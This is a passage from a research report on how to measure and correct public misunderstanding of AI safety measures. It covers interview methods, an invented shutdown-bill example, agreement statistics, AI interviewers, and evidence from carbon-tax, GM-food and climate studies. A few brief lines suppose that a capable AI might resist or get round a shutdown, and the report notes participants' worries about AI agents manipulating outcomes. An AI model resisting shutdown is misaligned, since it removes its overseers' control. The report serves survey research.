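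A second method is to interview people one at a time, beginning with very broad questions. *Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) describes interviews about smart meters, which let utility companies charge more for electricity at busy times. The interviewers first asked only what people had heard about the meters. People liked them, but wrongly expected them to give advice on saving electricity with particular appliances. If the interviewers had started by asking about peak prices, they would have corrected this mistake before recording it.

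Ten to fifteen interviews are often enough to find the most common beliefs, because new beliefs soon stop appearing, but they are far too few to show how common each belief is. Interviewers have to resist correcting people, which Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom have found especially hard for experts on the subject. They advise against using focus groups for this purpose, since people tend to keep quiet about beliefs the rest of the group doesn't share.

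Third, the researchers compare each interview with the diagram and note what the person got right, got wrong or left out. In interviews about childhood vaccines, for example, people described how a vaccine protects the child who receives it but did not mention that it also protects the community. An omission is weaker evidence than an error, because people don't say everything they know. Interviewees may also raise something the experts overlooked, which the researchers can then add to their list.

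Fourth, the researchers use a questionnaire to count how many people in a larger sample hold each belief. Finally, they write an explanation that addresses the most common mistakes and test it in a randomised trial.

### An invented example: a shutdown requirement

This example is invented. Suppose a bill covers companies that have spent more than $100 million training a model. It requires them to be able to stop every copy of the model running on computers they control, and to practise doing so once a year. Each company decides for itself when to use this ability.

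The main path through the experts' diagram has five boxes: the model does something dangerous, staff notice, the company decides to stop it, the model's copies stop running, and the harm ends. Other arrows lead into and out of this path. Better monitoring helps staff notice sooner, fear of losing customers may delay the decision, and practice speeds up the shutdown. Copies on other people's computers may keep running, and the shutdown may harm a hospital that relies on the model.

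The interviewer begins by asking, "What have you heard about laws on switching off AI?" After a few prompts such as "Can you tell me more?", the interviewer reads out a one-sentence description of the bill, asks what would happen if it passed, and then asks about particular arrows. The interviewer would not ask, "Are you worried that the government might misuse the switch?", because that would suggest that the government had one.

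| Question | Invented answer | Comparison with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Who would decide to switch a model off? | "The president. He'd have a button." | Wrong, because the company decides |
| Which AI would the law cover? | "Anything with AI in it, so my phone too." | Wrong, because it covers only very expensive models on computers the company controls |
| What about copies that other people have downloaded? | "They'd all go off at once. That's why I like it." | Wrong, and a reason for support |
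| Would the switch work? | "A really clever AI would find a way round it." | A forecast, which the text can't settle |
| Could anything else go wrong? | "Hackers would go after the switch." | Missing from the diagram, so the experts should consider adding it |

The questionnaire presents the mistaken beliefs as statements that people mark true or false. One might be, "Under this law, a government official could order a company to switch off a model." People also rate how sure they are, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Suppose 450 of 1,000 people wrongly mark the statement true, and 200 of those 450 are at least 90% sure. Those 200 are misinformed, but many of the other 250 may have guessed.

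Suppose also that 48% of the 200 oppose the bill, compared with 24% of people who confidently give the right answer. The mistake may not have caused this difference, since people who distrust the government may be more likely both to assume that it would control the switch and to dislike any new law. Adjusting statistically for trust would help, though the researchers could never be sure they had adjusted for everything.

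Their draft explanation might begin, "The company would decide when to switch its model off. The government could not order it to." A few people from the intended audience read the draft aloud and say what they think it means. After any changes, the experts check that it is still accurate. Half of a new sample then reads the explanation, and the other half reads an unrelated text of the same length. If the false belief is much rarer among those who read the explanation but opposition is the same in both groups, that belief was probably not causing much of the opposition.

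### The experts can be wrong too

*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches in February 2014, found over 100 papers that used the method. Researchers had tested the resulting explanation against a control in only 12 of them, and only five of those reported assigning people at random. All 12 found some benefit, most often in people's knowledge. However, the controls varied widely, most studies recruited whoever was convenient, and only four tested the explanation on the people it was meant for. At least one of the method's inventors took part in each of the seven American studies. This is fairly good evidence that such explanations can teach people something, but weaker evidence that the full procedure works better than a cheaper one.

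The method also assumes that the experts' diagram is more accurate than the public's beliefs. This assumption might have been wrong for SB 1047, because Brookings misdescribed the April version of the shutdown requirement. If researchers had based their diagram on Brookings' account, they would have marked people who understood that version as misinformed.

Experts may also present forecasts as facts, for example about whether a highly capable model would resist a shutdown. Researchers can reduce these errors by working from a dated version of the bill's text, marking which of the diagram's arrows are forecasts, and asking some of the bill's informed opponents to check the diagram. These precautions would matter less for radon, where the science is more settled.

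It may be hard to persuade experts that they need to interview anyone. According to *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, in Issues in Science and Technology, people, including scientists, overestimate how well they understand each other, particularly when their backgrounds differ.

### Coding open answers

Interviews and open survey questions produce text, and researchers have to decide which beliefs it expresses. Usually two people read the same answers separately and mark, or "code", the beliefs in each one. If they often disagree, the categories may be too vague or too alike, and combining two of them can help. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom consider 70% agreement relatively good for a complicated set of categories. But two readers can agree on many answers by chance, especially if hardly anyone expresses the belief they are looking for.

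Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the readers agree no more often than they would by chance. In another invented example, two people read 100 answers about a shutdown requirement. They look for one common belief, that the government would hold the switch, and one rare belief, that the law would shut down the internet.

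| | Common belief | Rare belief |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers find it | 20 | 2 |
| Only the first reader finds it | 10 | 4 |
| Only the second reader finds it | 10 | 4 |
| Neither finds it | 60 | 90 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement | 0.58 | 0.887 |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Each reader finds the common belief in 30 of the 100 answers. If they marked answers at random at that rate, both would find it in 9% of answers (0.3 × 0.3) and both would miss it in 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree on 58%. They actually agree on 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. They agree more often on the rare belief mainly because it is usually absent. Of the ten answers where at least one reader finds it, both find it in two.

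*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with real data. Two readers rated how relevant interview answers were, from 1 to 5, and gave the same score 93% of the time. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.41 because almost every answer scored 5. When the same readers rated how specific the answers were, they gave the same score only 53% of the time, but weighted kappa was 0.63 because the scores varied more and most disagreements were by a single point.

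Two readers can have a high kappa and still misread the same answers. Both might take a joke about a president's red button literally, or read "the government should be able to stop it" as a belief about what the bill says. If an answer is ambiguous, the researcher learns more by asking the person what they meant than by asking a third reader.

### Cognitive interviews and comprehension checks

People can also misunderstand a survey question about a measure. In a cognitive interview, a person reads a draft question aloud, thinks aloud while answering it and may restate it in their own words. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom give the example of inflation surveys in which researchers replaced the technical word with "prices in general". Some people understood this as inflation, but others thought of the prices they had been paying themselves, perhaps for petrol. The simpler wording may have made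 their answers differ more.

The AI Policy Institute's question about a guaranteed "off switch" would be a good one to test in interviews where people restate a question and think aloud as they answer. One person might restate it as "companies should be able to stop their own models" and another as "I should be able to turn off the AI on my phone". Both would count towards the 86% in favour. A dozen interviews could show that people read the question in two ways, but not how many of the 86% read it each way. Interviews can also make people seem more careful than they normally are, since someone thinking aloud in front of a researcher may notice a word they would skim over at home.

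Comprehension checks are questions that test whether people have understood the measure, and a pollster can put them to a whole sample. Attention checks only catch people who aren't reading, so someone who ticks the third box as instructed may still wrongly think the bill covers every startup in the country.

Guessing makes true/false results hard to interpret. Suppose 70% of people answer correctly. If nobody holds a firm false belief, only 40% know the answer, and half of the other 60% have guessed right. But if 20% firmly believe the wrong answer, 60% know the right one and the remaining 20% are guessing. Asking people how confident they are in their answers helps distinguish the two cases. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom prefer confidence ratings to a "don't know" option, which can hide beliefs that people hold only weakly. They also prefer true/false questions to multiple choice, because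 a list of answers gives more clues.

The order of the questions also affects the answers. A comprehension check before the support question may draw attention to a detail that people would otherwise have ignored. If the check comes afterwards, some people may choose the answer that best justifies the opinion they have just given. Pollsters can measure the effect of the order by randomizing it. People can also remember false statements from the check as true, so it makes sense to give everyone the correct answers at the end.

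When some respondents fail a comprehension check, it is better to report support for the whole sample first, and then separately for people who passed and people who failed. If pollsters remove everyone who fails, the results describe only the kind of people who pass. Those people are probably better educated or more interested in AI, and might have had different opinions anyway.

### Reasons and trade-offs

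To learn why people like or dislike a measure, researchers need to ask about more than what people think it requires. For *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021), the economist Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed Americans about income and estate taxes. She asked open questions about what came to mind when they thought of these taxes, and tested what they knew. She also asked how they thought the taxes affected the economy and different groups of people, whether the taxes were fair, and how much they trusted the government. Their views on fairness and government accounted for more of their support than their beliefs about economic costs.

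A survey of this kind about AI audits could ask whether audits would catch dangerous models, raise prices or harm small companies, and whether the auditors would be honest. It might find that most opponents know what an audit is but expect auditors to go easy on the companies that pay them, in which case a better description of the audit would not win them over. However, people may hold such a belief because they already oppose the proposal. Stantcheva therefore also showed randomly chosen people short videos about the effects of taxes, to test whether changing one belief changed their support.

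In a conjoint experiment, such as the one Lundgren and Tallberg ran in seven countries, people choose between proposals with randomly varied features. The main result is usually the "average marginal component effect", which is how much changing one feature changes the chance that people choose a proposal, averaged over all combinations of the other features.

Suppose an experiment varies who can order a shutdown and which developers the law covers. The table shows how often people choose each of the four possible proposals, again with invented numbers.

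| Who can order a shutdown | Law covers only the largest developers | Law covers all developers |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 62% | 48% |
| A government official | 58% | 32% |

Giving the power to an official lowers support for the proposal by 4 points if the law covers only the largest developers and by 16 points if it covers everyone. If the two versions are equally common, the average effect is −10 points. If nine in ten proposals covered only the largest developers and the percentages in the table stayed the same, the average would be about −5. The average effect therefore depends on the mix of proposals in the experiment and can be misleading about a particular bill.

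A feature's average effect can also be misleading about what most people want. The political scientists Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik showed in 2022 that this effect can be positive even if most people dislike the feature, as long as the minority who like it care much more.

Lundgren and Tallberg reported a slightly different figure, the marginal mean, or how often people choose proposals that have a given feature. Their safety feature had only two values, so the 12-point gap between their means is also the average effect of changing from one to the other. They also had people rate each proposal separately, and even proposals with the less popular features scored above the midpoint on average. In a forced choice, people can reject a proposal they would accept on its own.

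Participants in a conjoint experiment don't have to say what they think a feature means. If they avoid proposals in which "an official can order a shutdown", some may distrust officials, while others may think the official could switch off the internet. A researcher could find out how they understood the feature by asking them to explain one of the proposals in their own words after they have made their choices.

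### AI interviewers

Open interviews are expensive, so most researchers can do only a few. An AI interviewer can ask thousands of people what they think a measure means and respond to their answers. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues tried this in Germany with migration policy (*AI Conversational Interviewing*, 2026). Participants talked or typed to an AI for about ten minutes and then completed a standard survey.

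The interviews revealed differences that the survey's scale did not. Supporters of two parties, the SPD and the FDP, differed by little more than a point on an 11-point scale of views on immigration. But 19% of the passages from SPD supporters concerned whether society would hold together, compared with 9% for FDP supporters. Wuttke and colleagues treat these contrasts as illustrations, not population estimates. Interviews about AI audits might show that two people who rate their opposition at eight out of ten object to different things.

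Of the 1,039 people assigned to an interview, only 571 were in the final analysis. About a quarter were lost because they had to type in an identification number by hand, and the researchers could not match their interviews to their surveys. Many others dropped out, especially when they had to speak instead of typing. People who typed gave shorter answers after about the tenth exchange. In early tests, a newer model, GPT-5, strayed off the subject and asked too many questions, so the researchers went back to GPT-4o. Repeating the study with another model may therefore produce quite different interviews.

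An AI model divided the transcripts into 16,034 passages and suggested a category for each, and trained researchers then checked its work. Agreement between the researchers was high, but they may have agreed simply because they accepted the same suggestions. It would be a better test to have them code a sample without seeing the suggestions.

Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 university students to an AI or a human interviewer for a typed conversation about getting help with their studies.

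| Average per interview | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Total length of answers, in characters | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Length of each answer, in characters | 112 | 150 |
| Relevance, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Specificity, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The AI collected more text, but its interviewees gave somewhat shorter and less specific answers. The differences in length and specificity were not statistically significant. With so few students, human interviewers could still have been noticeably better, by up to about 0.7 points in specificity. Five students interviewed by the AI skipped a total of 22 questions, while no one interviewed by a human skipped any. On the first day, the AI repeated questions and once produced long, irrelevant passages, so the researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system. A stronger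 model might do better, since this one was very small by current standards. The human interviewers, who were not experts, might also have done better face to face than by typing.

A longer interview is not necessarily more informative, because someone who has never thought about a shutdown requirement may run out of beliefs after five questions and then make up opinions to satisfy an interviewer who keeps asking. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), an analysis of 16,940 interview answers, found that relevance best predicted whether an answer contributed to a study's findings, while clarity was not a significant predictor. A muddled answer about who controls the shutdown switch can be useful to a researcher studying misunderstandings, but an AI interviewer might tidy it up too soon. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns that AI interviewers may misunderstand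 people, ask shallow follow-up questions or leave details out of their summaries.

### AI agents that speak for people

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026), written mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested AI agents that interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf. In the main study, 746 Americans took part in three processes in random order. Each process was meant to divide a budget among four priorities on a subject such as AI and cybersecurity. In one, the person's agent debated with four others that represented simulated people. In another, the person debated directly with four AI agents. In the third, a single AI interviewed the person and wrote the policy alone.

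People rated their satisfaction at an average of 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for having an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. The paper's summary reports that agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part directly, but that figure comes from the most favourable of three measures. The same calculation gives about 58% when people compared the three processes side by side, and 40% from ratings they gave during the discussions.

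None of the three processes had a human interviewer, so the study does not show whether people would have told a person the same things. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but an agent can accurately represent a view that rests on a misunderstanding. One of the cybersecurity priorities was that companies "get certification" for their AI. Someone who took this to mean government approval of every model could reject it, and their agent would argue against it without anyone noticing the error. To catch this, an agent would have to ask what people thought certification involved before asking how much money certification should get.

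The process also affected the opinions it was supposed to represent. After an agent represented them, people changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, since few people would divide a budget exactly the same way twice. Researchers who want to know people's original beliefs should still record them before any discussion begins.

Other failures concerned fairness. One participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled", and 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation. Their worry seems justified, because in a separate experiment with simulated people, having an agent in the discussion brought the final budget about 6 points closer to what a person wanted. Telling the agent to be as uncooperative as possible, instead of as cooperative as possible, brought the budget about 3 points closer.

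The simulated people also seemed too easy to satisfy. When their agents drafted rules for groups of AI systems, every discussion ended as early as the process allowed because the agents already agreed. In 69% of cases, simulated people found the rule they most wanted in a policy written by a group they had not belonged to. Real people are unlikely to agree so readily about a bill, so simulated people are a poor substitute when a researcher is looking for misunderstandings.

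### Paid respondents and AI-written answers

Many of these studies recruit people through websites that pay them to take part. These participants are comfortable with computers and used to answering questions, and they may know more about AI than the general public. Anthis and colleagues used quotas for age, gender, race and politics, but these do not correct for such differences. A paid sample can be good enough to show which misreadings exist or to compare two randomly assigned explanations, but it is much less reliable for estimating how many voters believe a bill covers startups.

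Paid respondents may also ask a chatbot to write their answers. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported in 2025 that about a third of participants on a popular research platform said they had used AI to help with open-ended questions. This practice is especially damaging in research on misunderstanding, because a person who thinks a shutdown requirement would give the president control of the switch might paste in a fluent, correct description of the requirement, and the researcher would count them as well informed. Comprehension checks would not catch them if they looked up those answers too.

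Researchers can block pasting or look for answers that arrive implausibly fast, but participants can still retype a chatbot's reply. Guven and colleagues held their interviews on campus partly to avoid this problem, though the students still used their own devices. Answers are harder to fake in a spoken, in-person interview. Even a few dozen such interviews, with people recruited outside the paid websites, would help show whether people who answer for themselves misread a proposal in the same ways as a large online sample.

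## How much opposition has misunderstanding caused on other issues?

Once researchers know how many people misread a proposal, they can ask how much opposition would disappear if everyone understood it. Economists and psychologists have studied this question longer for carbon taxes, genetically modified food and climate change than for AI.

### From false beliefs to opposition

A false belief causes opposition only if the people who hold it would oppose the measure less without it. The opposition it causes is therefore roughly the share of the public who hold the belief, multiplied by the fall in opposition among them once they believe the truth. Suppose 40% of the public wrongly think that a bill covers small startups, and that believing the truth would cut opposition among them from 60% to 45%. The false belief then accounts for 40% of 15 points, or 6 points of total opposition. If 35%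 of everyone else opposes the bill, the whole picture looks like this:

| | Share of the public | Oppose now | Oppose if everyone knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the false belief | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| Everyone else | 60% | 35% | 35% |
| Total | 100% | 45% | 39% |

An ordinary poll would show only the "oppose now" column. A pollster who multiplied the 25-point gap between the two groups by 40% would overestimate the opposition caused by misunderstanding at 10 points, because the people who had been mistaken still oppose the bill more than everyone else does after learning the truth. As with the invented shutdown bill, distrust of government could explain both the mistake and the opposition, or people may have disliked the bill first and then believed the bad things they heard about it. Researchers can't use a correlation between ignorance and opposition to distinguish these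 explanations, so they need something that changes the belief and nothing else.

People may also hear a correction without believing it. If a false belief was causing 6 points of opposition and only half of the people who held it believed the correction, opposition would fall by 3 points.

An estimate of how much opposition misunderstanding causes should also count the mistakes that lead people to support a bill. Suppose another 30% of the public wrongly think the bill would remove chatbots from schools, and that learning the truth would raise opposition among them from 20% to 30%. Correcting both mistakes would remove 6 points of opposition and add 3, for a net drop of 3 points.

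### Carbon taxes in France

France raised its carbon tax from €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2014 to €44.60 in 2018, then abandoned further increases when the Yellow Vests, a movement that began over fuel prices, protested across the country. A few months later, for *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (2020), Douenne and Fabre asked 3,002 French people about a different kind of carbon tax. It would add €50 per tonne, or about 11 cents per litre of petrol, and the government would pay every adult an equal share of the revenue, €110 a year.

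Rich households burn more fuel than poor ones, so most people would receive more than they paid. Douenne and Fabre used official data on household spending to estimate that 70% of households would gain. Only 14% of respondents thought their own household would, and 70% opposed the tax.

The researchers then tried to correct people. They used each person's answers about heating and driving to predict whether the household would gain or lose, told the person the result, and added that such predictions were right five times out of six. Of the people who had expected to lose but were told they would gain, only 12% accepted this. Of the much smaller group who had expected to gain but were told they would lose, 82% accepted it.

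To measure how much the belief itself mattered, Douenne and Fabre also described versions of the tax that paid only people below a certain income. They varied the cut-off at random, so that of two people with the same income, one might qualify and the other might not. Suppose that qualifying makes 20 more people in every 100 think they won't lose, and 10 more accept the tax. Then the belief raises acceptance by 50 points among the people whose minds it changed. (These numbers are invented, but the real estimates ranged from 43 to 57 points, depending on the method.)

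These results allow a rough calculation. About 45% of the sample expected to lose although the researchers estimated that they would gain. Multiplying that by 50 points gives about 23 points of opposition, or a third of the 70% who were against the tax. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because some of the estimates were wrong and the people whose beliefs changed may have been unusually easy to persuade. But since only 12% accepted the correction, sending it to everyone would have reduced opposition by only about 3 points, and would have slightly increased it among people who learned that they would lose.

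Douenne and Fabre went further in this early version of the paper, estimating that approval could reach 90% if people also believed that the tax would help the poor and the environment. That figure is hard to accept because the researchers counted as mistaken the two-thirds of respondents who said the tax would not be effective in reducing pollution and fighting climate change. By the researchers' own estimate, the tax would cut French emissions by just 0.8%, so someone who calls it ineffective may have a higher standard for effectiveness. In the published version, *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022), Douenne and Fabre say the information they gave respondents had small effects on beliefs.

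People who already opposed the tax, or who sympathised with the Yellow Vests, were the least likely to accept good news about it. Douenne and Fabre attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it suits what they already believe. They admit that respondents may also have thought the researchers were biased. Distrust of government is a third possible explanation. In a survey Douenne and Fabre cite, 51% of Americans did not trust their government to pay out such a dividend. Someone with that doubt understands the plan but expects the government to break its promise, so their opposition does not come from misunderstanding.

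Rivers, Woerman and Yassin (2023), in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion (2022)*, reanalysed the data. They confirmed that the personal predictions changed what people believed, but urged caution about which groups had most resisted the predictions. They did not recheck how beliefs affected support, so the 50-point estimate still rests on the original analysis.

The survey's timing also matters. In a later summary, Douenne and Fabre note that about half of French people accepted an unspecified rise in the carbon tax both before and after the protests. A survey in a calmer year might have found fewer mistaken beliefs, or more people willing to give them up.

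### Climate policies in twenty countries

Information worked better in a much larger study. For *Fighting Climate Change*, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 40,000 people in 20 countries in 2021 and 2022. One group watched a short video about the damage climate change would do in their country. Another watched a five-minute video explaining how three policies would work and whom they would affect: a carbon tax with equal cash payments, a ban on new petrol and diesel cars, and a programme of green public investment. A third group watched both videos, and a control group watched neither.

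The policy video increased support for the carbon tax in every country except Mexico. On average, support was 27% higher than in the control group. That would be about 10 percentage points in a country where 37% supported the tax, the average for the richer countries. The share of people who thought the tax would benefit those on low incomes rose from 30% to 47%. The video had less effect on support for the car ban, and the least on support for the investment programme, which was already popular.

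The video about the damage made people more worried, and more willing to sign a petition or give money to plant trees, but it hardly changed their views of the policies. General knowledge of climate change also predicted support only weakly. People's views depended much more on whether they thought a policy would cut emissions, hurt the poor or cost their household money.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also tested how misleading correlations are by using those between beliefs and support to predict how much the videos would change people's views. The predictions were close for the car ban and the investment programme but less accurate for the carbon tax. Correlations can therefore be a fair guide, but the researchers needed the experiment to find that out.

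These results are hard to use in the calculation. The video gave people arguments and new facts as well as correcting mistakes, so some of the people it persuaded may have held no false beliefs beforehand. Viewers also answered the questions soon after watching, without hearing anyone argue the other side. And the French respondents had received only a prediction, in the middle of a national revolt, which could explain why they were harder to persuade than people who watched a calm explanation two years later.

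Canada and Switzerland were already paying carbon-tax revenue back to residents when Matto Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed them for a study published in 2022. People in both countries underestimated how much they received. Telling them the true amount had very little effect on support for the tax in Switzerland and reduced it in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. Underestimating the payments therefore seems to have caused hardly any of the opposition.

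People who worry about climate change also make mistakes. Most respondents in the 20-country survey thought it would cause more volcanic eruptions, and half of those in richer countries thought halving emissions would be enough to stop global warming. Someone who supports a modest policy because they believe it would solve the problem might give up on it or want a stricter one after learning that it wouldn't.

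### Genetically modified food

Studies of genetically modified food are often cited as proof that its opponents are ignorant. Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, asked people how well they understood these foods, then tested them on general science and genetics with statements such as "All plants and animals have DNA". More than 2,000 American and European adults took part, according to CU Boulder's *Genetically modified food opponents know less than they think, research finds* (2019). The more strongly people opposed the foods, the lower they scored and the more they thought they knew. The same was true of gene therapy, but not of climate change. The researchers suspected that climate change had become so political that people's views depended more on their political allegiance than on their knowledge.

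The finding resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, but it doesn't show how much opposition ignorance causes. The study didn't teach participants any genetics, so it couldn't test whether learning some would change their minds. The test also covered textbook science rather than modified crops or the rules that govern them. A person can know what DNA is and still object to a few companies owning the patents on seeds. Robinson's *Are GM food opponents stupid?* (2019) attacked the study on behalf of GMWatch, a group that campaigns against modified food.

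Research on genetically modified food offers evidence both for and against the idea that misunderstanding causes opposition. In 2016, Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin reported that 64% of Americans in their survey opposed genetically modified food. Of those opponents, 71% said they would want to prohibit it no matter how small the risks and how great the benefits. If they meant it, correcting false beliefs about the risks would hardly reduce their opposition. But Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues found in 2019 that students who spent five weeks learning the science behind genetically modified food became more positive about it. The students may have been more open-minded than the opponents in the 2016 survey, and few voters will take a five-week course.

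Opposition can also fall without anyone learning any science. In 2018, Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared attitudes toward genetically modified food in Vermont, which had briefly required labels on it, with attitudes in the rest of the United States. They estimated that the labels had reduced opposition by 19%. Shoppers can't learn from a label whether modified food is safe, but they can use it to avoid the food, and people may fear something less when they can refuse it.

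### Knowledge and polarisation over climate change

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested whether ignorance makes people complacent about climate change. They measured 1,540 American adults' knowledge of basic science and skill with numbers, then asked them to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. People who scored higher were very slightly less worried, though they should have been more worried if ignorance caused complacency. The correlation was −0.05 for science and −0.09 for numbers, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one.

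Respondents who favoured equality and collective action rated the risk at 7.4 on average, while those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom rated it at 3.15. Respondents who knew more worried slightly more in the first group (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less in the second (−0.12), so the two groups were furthest apart among the best-informed. The pattern was the same for nuclear power.

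Kahan and colleagues explain this as a sensible response to social pressure. A person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but an oil worker who worries about warming may lose friends, and so may an English professor who calls it a hoax. Clever people are better at finding reasons to agree with their own side. The political scientist Arthur Lupia told Science News (*Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy*) that some of the most knowledgeable critics listen to experts only to prepare counterarguments.

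This study is good evidence that more science education would not produce agreement, but weaker evidence about why, because it is a single survey and the correlations within each group are tiny compared with the gap between the groups. Kahan and others later ran an experiment in which people who were good with numbers misread data that contradicted their politics. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment and reported in 2021 that politics affected people's answers, but they found little sign that the effect was stronger among people who were better with numbers.

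The kind of knowledge matters too. Kahan tested people on whether antibiotics kill viruses and whether electrons are smaller than atoms, which has little to do with the climate. When Jing Shi and colleagues asked people in six countries about the causes of climate change, those who knew more were more concerned, even after accounting for their values (*Knowledge as a driver of public perceptions about climate change reassessed*, 2016). This is still a correlation, so it may be that worried people had read more about the causes.

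### The deficit model and the Cumbrian sheep farmers

Critics of the deficit model doubt that facts change minds, and many also object to its assumption that when experts and the public disagree, the public must be the side that lacks knowledge. The sociologist Brian Wynne made this objection in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), a study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England.

In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster on the Cumbrian hills. In June, the British government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there, which officials expected to last about three weeks. Scientists thought the caesium would bind to the soil, so that grass would soon stop absorbing it. This was true of the clay soils they had studied, but in the acidic, peaty soil of the hills, plants could still absorb the caesium. The last restrictions in Cumbria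 ended in 2012.

The experts also knew little about hill farming. They kept sheep in fenced plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral would reduce contamination. Farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would do badly in pens, and the scientists eventually abandoned the experiment. If a survey in the summer of 1986 had asked whether the danger would pass within weeks, it would have marked a sceptical farmer as misinformed and a trusting one as correct.

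Wynne concluded that the farmers were judging the institutions as much as the science. Many remembered the 1957 fire at the nearby Windscale nuclear site and thought officials had hidden the extent of the contamination. They had also watched the experts make confident forecasts about Chernobyl and quietly replace them. A clearer explanation of caesium chemistry would not have addressed that complaint, and the explanation experts would have given in 1986 was wrong.

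The case shows that experts can be the ones who misunderstand, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Wynne relied on interviews in one area, about a subject the farmers had a lifetime of experience with. Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) that the farmers were uncertified experts on sheep and hills rather than laypeople. On this view, the lesson is to consult people with relevant experience, without treating every public doubt as equal to scientific knowledge.

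Defenders of the deficit model can point to a 2008 study in which Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science were slightly more favourable to it. That correlation is too small to explain most disputes, and it doesn't establish that knowledge causes support. Experiments are more persuasive. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark reported in 2016 that a 400-word explanation of the greenhouse effect made Americans, including conservatives, more willing to accept that humans are warming the planet. Together with the policy videos, this is good evidence that explanations can change some minds if they address the point people are unsure about. The deficit model is wrong as a general account of why people oppose things, but a false belief about a particular measure can still cause a lot of opposition, as it did in France.

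### Which results apply to AI?

The French estimate depends on people's belief that the carbon tax would make them poorer, and few beliefs give someone a stronger reason to oppose a measure. Developers would pay for most AI audits, so a voter who misjudges the price of an audit has little to lose personally. Mistakes about AI safety measures may therefore cause less opposition per person than mistakes about a carbon tax. This would change if opponents persuaded people that a pause would take away the chatbot they use at work, or if a survey respondent owned a startup and thought the law would fine it.

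How much of the opposition a correction could remove depends on trust. French respondents discounted good news from two researchers with no obvious stake in the tax. Voters might be more suspicious of a reassurance about Anthropic's draft bill if it came from Anthropic, since most Americans have little confidence that AI companies will behave responsibly. The Cumbrian case also shows the risk of promising too much in a correction. If a developer or an agency promises that a test will catch every dangerous model and one gets through, people will have good reason to doubt the next promise, even a true one.

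Party loyalty seems to have been the main obstacle in Canada, but it is weaker on AI so far. In the 2026 polls, Republicans and Democrats nearly agreed on specific safeguards, though not on whether AI was developing too quickly. AI still looks more like modified food than climate change, so explanations have a better chance than they would if people already knew their party's position. But the president has publicly opposed a slowdown, and if Republican voters come to see audits as a Democratic cause, they may treat a correction like an opponent's argument.

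The effect of the issue's newness is harder to predict. People who have only just heard of a shutdown requirement probably hold their beliefs about it loosely, so they may give up a false belief easily, but they can pick up a new false one just as easily. Douenne and Fabre cite research on carbon-tax referendums in Washington State, where support fell substantially once the proposals entered public debate. An experiment on a measure that nobody is campaigning against could therefore make corrections look more effective than they would be a month before a vote.

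## Does explaining an AI safety measure change understanding or support?

Most experiments on messages about AI tell people about its dangers and then ask how worried they are, rather than trying to correct a mistake about a particular measure. But worry, correct understanding of a measure and support for it can each change without the others. For example, someone who reads that a chatbot helped plan an attack may become more worried and want the government to act, but still believe that an audit means official approval of every model. Learning what an audit involves may make someone less worried, or persuade them that audits are too weak to be worth having.

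Inferring one of these outcomes from another is risky. Dreksler and colleagues note in their review that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, but can be more worried about certain risks. More worry doesn't always come with more confidence in the remedy either. In the experiment on anthropomorphic language, people who read about AI disasters lost some confidence in safety testing.

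Some studies measure only worry. Clearer Thinking, for example, asked people how concerned they were about AI before and after showing them 16 possible harms. In a pilot study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson asked about both worry and support for federal regulation, but the design was weak. Each of 100 people read one of four texts about the risks of AI, then rated how much it had changed their views. Nobody answered the questions before reading, and no comparison group read an unrelated text. The results therefore depend on people noticing changes in their views and reporting them honestly, even though they could easily guess which answer the author hoped for.

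### Which warnings make people want to act?

Campaigners often want action more than understanding. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that they should talk to the public about jobs and children instead of extinction. On October 20 and 21, 2025, the researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk (mainly human extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

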